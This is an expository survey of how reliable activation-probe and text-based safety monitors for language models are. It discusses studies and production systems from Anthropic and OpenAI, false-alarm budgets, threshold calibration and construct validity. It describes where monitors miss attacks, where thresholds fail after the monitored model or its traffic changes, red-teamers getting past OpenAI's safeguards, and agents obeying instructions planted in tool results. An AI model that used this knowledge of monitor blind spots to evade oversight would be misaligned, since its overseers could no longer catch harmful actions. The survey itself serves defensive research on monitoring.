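McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose a much broader target than cyber misuse. They trained probes to detect conversations in which a language model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, for example because a user wants medical or investment advice. The probes used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model.

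GPT-4o generated all the training data, first producing situations with high and low stakes and then messages that users might send in them, in varying tones, styles and languages. The first attempts relied too heavily on particular words, such as "minor" or "trivial". McKenzie and colleagues therefore trained a classifier using only which words occur in a message, and removed the examples whose stakes could be predicted from the words alone.

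McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes on six existing datasets, five of natural text and one synthetic, including medical notes, conversations about mental health, and records of models using software tools. The probes performed well despite the change from the development data. On the development datasets, the best design had a mean AUROC above 0.95. On the test datasets, the probes ranked conversations about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute, but larger language models did better.

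The most successful designs used all the tokens, and taking a maximum generally worked less well. The reverse was true for very long cyber prompts. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on its whole context, whereas a cyberattack can be contained in one sentence of a long prompt. The choice between an average and a maximum should therefore depend on the intended use.

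Despite the good ranking, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone if every false alarm affected a user. They see the probe as a filter for which false alarms on 20% to 40% of ordinary conversations would be acceptable, because each would only trigger a second check by a language model. Other researchers have since re-analysed the data at fixed false positive rates.

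McKenzie and colleagues' labels are weaker evidence than the cybersecurity experts' labels. GPT-4o labelled the test datasets, and the researchers discarded conversations that it rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. They checked some labels by hand and found high agreement. But GPT-4o also wrote the training data, so a probe could score well by learning how GPT-4o classifies stakes, including any mistakes it makes. Real traffic also contains ambiguous conversations like those left out of the test.

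Training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the evaluation datasets considerably improved the probes' ranking, and with more examples the probes surpassed even a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Synthetic data still helped when 256 real examples were available. An operator who can label a few hundred of its own conversations would therefore do well to train on some of them and keep the rest for testing.

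McKenzie and colleagues also built a cascade. It sends the conversations closest to the median probe score to a language model and averages the two scores. The combination beat either part alone, even when the language model was worse than the probe. However, selecting conversations near the median suits their test sets, where half the conversations are high-stakes and the median therefore falls near the boundary between high and low stakes. If only one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary conversations, and the language model would receive cases that were never in doubt.

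### Monitors in production

A probe in a commercial product usually works alongside other safeguards. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but the error rates they report come from the research datasets. Anthropic has published more about how its probes behave on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system reads the answer together with the request and can stop the answer partway through.

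The probe has to score the conversation after every token, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same harmless paragraph, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. The probe could then score the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the exchange later turned harmful, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange brought a heavy penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token would not stop an answer.

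The probe alone was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe beat a small language model trained for the same task and nearly matched a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language models did, which an operator with many scientists among its users would notice.

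Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two language models. The two language models' scores correlated more with each other than with the probe's, so the probe could correct mistakes that the language models tended to share. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the test set, which may have slightly inflated the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

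In the production system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The final score is a weighted sum of both detectors' scores. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which records what a safeguard would have done without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. If the probe had blocked everything it escalated, it would have refused about 110 times as much traffic as the whole system.

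False alarms, meaning harmless exchanges that the system refused, made up at most 0.05% of the traffic. The number of harmful exchanges it missed is unknown because nobody labelled the rest of the traffic. To assess misses, Cunningham and colleagues rely on red teaming of the complete system. They count a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack draws sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

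| System | Computing cost | Vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and hard to dispute, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the production system were exactly as vulnerable per attempt as the cascade without a probe, red-teamers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding no more than one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it were as vulnerable as the previous generation, the chance would have been about 12%. The systems also guarded different models, and the rewards for red-teamers changed between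 them. The table supports the claim that Anthropic added a probe and cut costs by a factor of eight without an obvious loss of protection, but it is much weaker evidence that the probe improved protection.

OpenAI introduced activation monitors with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), activation classifiers monitor the two larger models in the family, Sol and Terra, as they write. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. Other activation classifiers work alongside an older classifier to help identify conversations about biology or cybersecurity. Conversations flagged by any of these topic classifiers go to a language model that OpenAI trained to apply its safety policy.

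OpenAI reports that the complete system caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% of those in cybersecurity. Experts and OpenAI staff checked the examples, which included borderline cases from real traffic and synthetic ones. The set is deliberately difficult, so the figures do not estimate the share of attacks caught in everyday use. OpenAI gives no false positive rate with these figures.

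They also don't measure the activation classifiers separately. The second stage can block a case only if the first stage flags it, so the first stage must have flagged at least 94.8% of the biology cases. But the first stage also includes the older classifier. The activation classifiers might have flagged nearly all of those cases, or they might have added only a few that the older classifier missed. To distinguish these possibilities, OpenAI would have to publish the system's recall with and without the activation classifiers, at the same false alarm rate.

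OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for the company's next model, reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the behaviour of the model itself, though they are easy to confuse with a monitor's recall. The activation classifiers, which carry over from GPT-5.6, are part of a separate layer.

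For all of these systems, results on a fixed test set do not establish how well a monitor will perform against people who adapt their attacks to evade it. The UK AI Security Institute found ways around OpenAI's cyber safeguards in every round of its testing.

These uses of activations all concern harmful content. To detect misaligned actions by the model itself, OpenAI relies in production on classifiers that check Astra's written reasoning and its actions. The production record of activation monitors therefore offers little evidence about whether they can detect hidden intent.

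### After the monitored model changes

OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. The toy probe with weights $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$ shows how reusing a classifier on a different model could fail. It gave a score of 0.73 to a text whose three tokens had the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). Suppose a new version of the model carries the same information but with the two entries swapped, so the activations become (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 3). The dot products are now −1, 2 and −1, their average is 0, and the score drops to 0.27 because the old weights no longer match the order of the entries.

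An update could also do damage that does not show up in AUROC, which depends only on how the texts are ranked. If it lowered every total by 1 before the sigmoid, the ranking would stay the same, but the score of 0.73 would fall to 0.5, and a threshold between those values would no longer catch the text. In a cascade, the same shift would change how many prompts reach the second stage, and therefore the compute used and the number of misses.

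Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested the probe alone on activations from Claude Sonnet 4, but the production system uses a probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. The 1.4% attack success rate is good evidence that their way of building a probe works, but it does not measure how well the production probe performs.

A text monitor's performance can change with the model it monitors. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the behaviour of two models, Sol itself and the newer Astra. At most output lengths, the monitor did worse on Astra when it could see only the chain of thought and when it could see everything the model wrote. When it could see only the actions and final answers, it did better on Astra, although OpenAI attributes part of that gain to the monitor's mistakes on Sol. The monitor was the same in each comparison, so its performance on one model was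 a poor guide to its performance on the other. A new model may write different answers and attract different users, so an activation monitor faces this problem in addition to the change in what the monitor's weights mean.

When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it implemented the same set of safeguards that it had described in July. An operator who wants to rely on the July recall figures for an updated model needs to measure recall again on that model. This takes fairly little work for a monitor that screens requests, because the developer can run the old labelled requests through the new model, retrain the probe on the new activations, and repeat the test on the requests held out of training. A monitor that screens answers needs more work, because the new model will write new answers and someone has to label them. In both cases the developer also needs a recent sample of ordinary traffic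 to reset the threshold.

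## Does a high ranking score make a usable alarm?

McKenzie and colleagues' best probe ranked high-stakes conversations well, yet caught only 43% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. The two results are compatible because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while an operator uses only one. Suppose that two monitors both have an AUROC of 0.95:

- Monitor A scores 5% of harmless requests above every attack, and the other 95% below every attack.
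- Monitor B scores 95% of attacks above every harmless request, and the other 5% below every harmless request.

With either monitor A or monitor B, a random attack scores higher than a random harmless request 95% of the time. But if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless requests, monitor A catches no attacks, because more than 1% of harmless requests score higher than every attack. Monitor B catches 95% of attacks with no false alarms.

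Real detectors can behave like monitor A. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that read a model's internals, using twelve families of jailbreak and four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. On Llama 2, its AUROC was 0.94 for a family of attacks that add a specially chosen suffix to a harmful request. At a threshold that flagged 5.4% of real users' harmless prompts, MTK caught 11% of these attacks. At a slightly lower threshold, which flagged 7.6% of the harmless prompts, it caught all of them, because the other attacks' scores were bunched just below the stricter threshold.

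A detector with a higher AUROC can also be a worse alarm. On Llama 3, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.96 over the twelve families and caught 17% of attacks at a 1% budget. A plain linear probe had a lower AUROC, 0.94, but caught 42%, the best result for any of the four detectors on any model.

### When bad interactions are rare

AUROC also ignores how rare the target property is, because it always compares one bad case with one harmless case. Suppose that a service handles one million interactions, 100 of them bad, and that its monitor catches 80% of the bad ones and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest:

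| | Interactions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 80 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,079 |

Only 0.8% of the alarms are correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of interactions is bad, the monitor detects a share $d$ of those, and its false positive rate is $f$, then Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are correct:

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

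Perfect detection would barely help, since only 100 of 10,099 alarms would be correct. At the original detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008% for half of the alarms to be correct.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. His example was an installation with one million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. A detector that caught all twenty of those records would still need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson believed operators would quickly learn to ignore a system that was mostly wrong, even if they had time to investigate every alarm, but he did not test this.

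A second check by a language model would take little compute, since it would run on only about 1% of the traffic. If a person instead spent five minutes on each of the 10,079 alarms, the review would take 840 hours.

### Counting false alarms per task

An operator also has to decide what a false positive rate counts. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task by using tools, may call ten tools before it finishes. A monitor that scores every call has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer task, just as MultiMax does in a longer prompt. Let $p$ be the probability of a false alarm at each of $n$ calls, and suppose that the calls are independent. A harmless task escapes interruption only if every call does, which has probability $(1-p)^n$. The false positive rate for the task is therefore

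$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a rate of 5% per call, it grows quickly:

| Calls in the task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate per task | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

To keep the rate for a ten-call task at 5%, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.5% per call.

Calls within one task are rarely independent, though. If some feature of the task sets off the monitor at every call or at none, the share of tasks with an alarm stays at 5%. If no two alarms fall in the same task, the share is $np$, or 50% for ten calls. As Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, data on single calls are compatible with any share between 5% and 50%, so collecting more of them does not tell an operator how often tasks will be interrupted.

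The remedy is to set the threshold using the highest score from each harmless task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to single outputs, counting an output as flagged if any step crosses the threshold. Gao extends it to the whole task, because an agent may produce several outputs or make several attempts before the user gets a result.

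An alarm must also arrive in time to be useful. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained monitors to predict from the text record of an agent's run whether the run would fail. With the false alarm rate nominally set at 10% of successful runs, the monitors caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. On three of the four benchmarks, two older methods caught at least 81%, but their alarms came just before the run ended, too late for anyone to step in.

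### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

An operator sets the threshold using calibration cases, which are harmless cases kept out of training. Choosing the score that 5% of them exceed can produce a false positive rate above 5%, because the sample may happen to contain few high-scoring cases, which makes the threshold too low. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this method 1,000 times in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. About half of the thresholds had an actual false positive rate above 5%.

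An operator who wants more confidence has to choose a higher threshold, and the highest one that the data supply is the top score among the $m$ calibration cases. Let $t$ be the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all harmless cases exceed. The top calibration score is too low only if it falls below $t$, which requires all $m$ cases to fall below $t$. If the cases are independent, this has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. The operator wants that probability to be at most $\delta$, so

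$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

The inequality changes direction because $\log(1-\alpha)$ is negative. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05:

| False alarm budget $\alpha$ | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With fewer cases, this method cannot certify any finite threshold, and an operator who insists on the guarantee has to leave the alarm off. With more cases, the threshold can be lower. With 100, it can drop to the second-highest score for a 5% budget and the fifth-highest for a 10% budget. Ten attempts at the same task count as one case because they are not independent. Having the minimum number of cases does not guarantee detection, because a threshold can meet the budget and still miss every attack.

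Schirmer and colleagues describe a weaker guarantee, which keeps the false positive rate within budget on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. By their formula, it requires only 19 cases for a 5% budget and 9 for a 10% budget. With 23 cases and the top score as the threshold, the expected false positive rate is 1 in 24, or 4.2%, which is within both budgets. But there is a 31% chance that the true rate exceeds 5%, and a 9% chance that it exceeds 10%. The stricter guarantee makes more sense when one badly set threshold would do a lot of harm.

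These calculations use only harmless cases, so developers can do them even for a monitor of deceptive intent, whose detection rate they cannot measure directly. If deception is rare, an operator can set the threshold using ordinary, unlabelled sessions. The few deceptive ones will, if anything, raise the threshold and make false alarms rarer.

### When harmless traffic changes

Both guarantees assume that future harmless cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this assumption by setting thresholds to limit false positives to 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applying them to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. MTK's false positive rate rose to 12–27%, depending on the model, and a linear probe's rose to 12–20%. With 200 calibration cases, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. MTK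 raised fewer false alarms when they calibrated it on equally small samples of real users' prompts, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number.

Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the false positive rates back to around 5% but also lowered detection. On Vicuna, another of the chat models, the linear probe's average detection rate fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. The higher figure depended on a threshold that produced far too many false alarms.

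Adding missed attacks to a detector's reference data can help it catch them, but can also make it worse at catching other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling the suffix attacks, then reset the threshold. On Llama 3, detection of the suffix attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, both fell, from 44% to 32% for the suffix attacks and from 47% to 9.5% for the other families. An operator who changes the reference data to catch one kind of attack therefore has to measure detection of every attack family again.

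Monitors that read only text have similar trouble with thresholds. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail that raised no alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models. On 192 new harmless replies per model, it flagged 8% from one model and 36% from the other. If the calibration replies had been independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones, they would have certified a false positive rate of at most about 1.5%. But the request templates and source formats had both changed between the two sets, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

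Choosing a new threshold does not always make a monitor usable. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports five activation monitors with AUROCs above 0.99 on their original kind of data. On a set that pairs 70 harmless requests with similar harmful ones, each monitor flagged at least 48 of the harmless requests at its original threshold. The monitors also ranked these requests less accurately, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.86. Resetting the thresholds using similar pairs still left substantial errors.

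### Specifying what the alarm is supposed to do

Gao combines these requirements in an eight-field "Operational Validity Contract", which a developer fills in before testing a monitor. The right-hand column shows Gao's entries for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads tool results that contain planted instructions.

| Field | What it specifies | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor predicts | Whether the agent carries out the planted instruction |
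| Observability | What a monitor without activations could see at the same moment | Everything visible up to and including the tool result |
| Identity | What must not occur in both training and test data | The user's task |
| Timing | When the monitor produces its score | At the next request to the model, before the agent acts |
| Unit | What counts as one case | One security scenario, with ten attempts |
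| Comparator | The rival that uses no activations | Word statistics, details of the tools, and forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model |
| Calibration | The data and rule for setting the threshold | Highest scores from separate harmless cases, at 95% confidence |
| Cost | What alarms and misses cost | False alarms on safe attempts against hits on unsafe ones; the cost of review is unknown |

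A claim about a monitor's performance is specific to the conditions under which it was tested. For example, if a developer tests a monitor on single attempts and then uses it on an agent that retries ten times, the developer needs a further argument to show that the earlier false positive rate still applies.

The contract leads to three levels of claim, each of which requires everything below it:

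1. **Accessible representation.** A probe fixed during development ranks new cases well. The activations therefore contain information that predicts the target.
2. **Restricted predictive value.** Activations also improve on a capable text-based comparator that has the same information at the same moment, by more than chance would explain. The gain is relative to that comparator, because the model computes its activations from the text.
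3. **Valid alarm policy.** The developer has set the threshold on separate data, the test contains enough target cases, the false positive rate stays within budget, and the detection rate reaches a minimum chosen beforehand.

Gao required a detection rate of at least 80% at budgets of both 5% and 10%, but did not propose this minimum as a universal standard. Even if an alarm policy is valid, acting on its alarms may not improve outcomes, and Gao treats that as a separate question.

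### Four monitors put to the test

Gao applied the contract to four tasks. The first uses McKenzie and colleagues' data on high-stakes conversations. In the second, the monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model starts its answer. The third is AgentDojo. The fourth is ST-WebAgentBench, in which an agent operates customer-management software and the monitor predicts whether the agent will fail. The combined monitor in each task uses both activations and the text-based comparator.

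| Task and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Detected, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Detected, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High-stakes conversations** | | | | | |
| Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| **Refusals** | | | | | |
| Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
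| Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| Combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| **AgentDojo** | | | | | |
| Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| Combined | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| **ST-WebAgentBench** | | | | | |
| Text | 0.850 | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| Activations | 0.874 | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
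| Combined | 0.871 | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |

Activations improved detection in two of the four tasks. For high-stakes conversations, adding them to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% budget by 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 43). At the 10% budget, the gain was 8 points, and the interval included zero. The text monitor relied on word statistics, so a language model would probably have been harder to improve on.

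The combined monitor still fell short of 80%, partly because calibration data were scarce. With 69 harmless cases, Gao had to use the highest score as the threshold for the 5% false-alarm budget. The monitor then raised false alarms on only 0.7% of harmless conversations. More calibration cases would have allowed a lower threshold and probably more detections.

For refusals, Gao had 372 calibration cases, so the threshold was less of a constraint. Even a less cautious threshold, without the 95% guarantee, caught only 75% of refusals at the 5% budget. Of the 969 test requests, 207 also appeared in the training data. On the other 762, adding activations still raised detection at the 5% budget from 62% to 71%, so the overlap does not explain the gain.

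The most striking failure was on AgentDojo, where a monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 but, at the 5% setting, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once. The two results are not directly comparable, because the AUROC compares single attempts while the detection rate counts cases of up to ten attempts, so Gao leaves this monitor out of a plot of AUROC against detection. The main activation monitor, which used only the last token, caught two of the 38 cases, but it also had a mediocre AUROC of 0.803 when calculated by case.

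The ten attempts may also explain some of the missed cases, since every harmless case gets several chances to produce a high score and raise the threshold. When Gao repeated the analysis with one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts per case. These samples are very small, and the two analyses cover different sets of cases.

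At the 10% setting, the threshold did not carry over from the calibration cases to the test cases. Calibration on 100 harmless cases should have kept the false positive rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. In the test, the main activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors each did so in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%. The text monitor did no better, so the failure was not specific to activations. The overall rates also hid differences between tasks. At the 5% setting, every correct alarm came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, as did both of the text monitor's false alarms.

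The web-agent monitors never raised an alarm because Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false positive budget. Gao reports this as an abstention because a 0% false positive rate would look like a success. Had Gao used the average guarantee that Schirmer and colleagues describe instead of a stricter one, 23 cases would have been enough for either budget.

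Gao concludes that the monitors for high-stakes conversations and refusals have restricted predictive value. The two agent monitors reach only the level of accessible representation, because activations did not reliably improve on text. None of the four qualifies as a valid alarm policy. Gao's rules for that level require a minimum number of test cases chosen in advance, which ruled out the first two monitors because Gao analysed their datasets after seeing earlier results. Those two would have failed anyway, since neither reached 80% detection.

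The refusal data also include a case where the monitor with the lower AUROC was the better alarm. Gao trained a version of the monitor to rank cases well only where the false positive rate is at most 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao ran this exploratory analysis after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. The example shows that AUROC and alarm performance can move in opposite directions, but not that this training reliably produces better alarms.

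The study's evidence has several limits. Gao is its only author, and the three tests that predict a model's behaviour used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than those in commercial products. AgentDojo had 38 unsafe cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set, and covered one kind of attack. Other researchers can recompute the results from the stored scores, but they cannot repeat the full experiments with the released material. Gao did not sample the tasks at random, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often activation monitors fail.

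Gao also did not measure the burden of reviewing alarms or blocking harmless actions, so it is unclear whether any operator could accept a false-alarm rate of 5% or 10%. In the example with one million interactions, a 5% rate would mean about 50,000 false alarms for 80 correct ones. Rare targets require much lower false-alarm rates, but of Gao's four tasks, only the refusal data contain the 299 harmless calibration cases needed to certify even a 1% rate.

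## Does the score track the intended property or something correlated with it?

A probe for harmful requests may respond partly to violent vocabulary. If most harmful requests in the data use violent words and most harmless ones do not, such a probe will rank the test cases well, and its threshold will meet the false alarm budget. But it may flag a user who asks how to kill a frozen program. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports errors of this kind. Its probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to make keyword matching fail, but on an independent set they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

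The probes for malicious inputs in *False Sense of Security* (2025) were more than 98% accurate on familiar kinds of data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar ones. The paper attributes this drop to the probes having learned superficial patterns. That is plausible, but the drop does not show which pattern is responsible, and a badly placed threshold could account for part of it.

### A concept from psychological testing

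Psychologists have long had this problem with tests of traits that nobody can observe directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended concept. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for a psychologist who only wants to predict sweating, but one who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. Scores that also correlated with friends' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with the students' career aims, would support the anxiety claim.

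Cronbach and Meehl held that investigators need construct validation whenever they have no criterion they accept as fully defining what they want to measure. Monitors for deceptive intent need it because no such criterion exists for deceptive intent. An operator monitoring for harmful requests does have one if they accept experts' labels as the definition of a harmful request, at least while the traffic stays the same.

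Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for two kinds of evidence that a test measures the intended trait. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not correlate too strongly with measures of other traits. One of their examples of failure is a test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness, so there was no evidence that they measured a separate ability. Campbell and Fiske also noted that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it, such as the format of a questionnaire. For a probe, the method includes the prompts that researchers used to build it.

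Messick (1995) emphasized in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. An interpretation can fail for either or both of two reasons. The test may be too narrow, as when a deception probe catches only explicit admissions, or the score may respond to something irrelevant, such as violent vocabulary.

### Control tasks

A probe might also learn its task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. In an early check for this problem, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. If the activations identify the word, a flexible probe can memorize that "dog" is a noun, even if the activations don't represent grammar.

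To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such a control task only by memorizing which word has which tag. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
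| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate, but the neural network is much better at memorizing, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4).

In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that this makes the control task trivial memorization, unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test indicated the opposite.

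A more serious problem for monitors is that control tasks cannot detect when a probe reads a correlated nuisance attribute, because the random labels are unrelated to both that attribute and the target property. Suppose a probe is meant to read a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service but actually reads their opinion of the food. If the two opinions usually agree, the probe will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they take high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the target. High selectivity makes memorization a less likely explanation, but it does not show which of several correlated properties the probe has read.

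Researchers can adapt a shuffled-label control to test for a specific confound if they identify it in advance. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a chain of thought will succeed when researchers patch them into another run of the model. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading only the position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but broke any other link between the states and success. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on the other, so position alone does not explain their performance.

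### Two perfect scores, only one of them clean

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with a small example why ranking tests can miss a nuisance. Let $T$ be 1 if a text has the target property and 0 if it lacks it, and let $N$ do the same for the nuisance. Compare two scores:

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the four possible kinds of text score as follows:

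| Target $T$ | Nuisance $N$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores rank every text with the target above every text without it, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if someone adds the nuisance to a text without changing the target, $s_1$ stays the same and $s_2$ rises by 0.5.

An operator who only wants an alarm can use $s_2$ here without losing accuracy, since a threshold of 0.75 gives the right answer in all four cases. But if the nuisance had more influence, with $\alpha = 1.5$, a text with only the nuisance would score 1.5 and a text with only the target would score 1, so the probe would rank them in the wrong order. This error might barely lower the AUROC. Suppose that 90% of the texts with the target have the nuisance, and 90% of those without the target lack it. Then the probe misranks only 0.1 × 0.1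 = 1% of the pairs that AUROC compares, and its AUROC is 0.99. If half of the texts in each group had the nuisance, the AUROC of the same score would be 0.75.

### Editing only the nuisance

Klein tested how far real probes depend on a nuisance in four settings, using two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each setting had pairs of texts that were supposed to differ only in the nuisance:

| Target | Nuisance | How the edits changed the nuisance | Pairs | Accepted |
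|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | People rewrote the review | 210 | 41% |
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | Gender | A language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names | 1,561 | 93% |
| Negative product review | Negation | A language model reworded phrases, such as "doesn't work" to "fails" | 1,427 | 58% |
| Negative product review | First person | A language model reworded phrases, such as "Would recommend" to "I would recommend" | 1,083 | 68% |

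The last column gives the share of pairs that both judges, two language models, accepted. One of them had also made the edits to the biographies and product reviews, but neither was told which text had been edited. To accept a pair, a judge had to find that the target was unchanged, that the edited text was no less fluent, and that its meaning had not changed in another major way. The judges also checked that the nuisance had changed, except in the product reviews, where a word list was used to check this and the judges checked that the opinion was equally strong.

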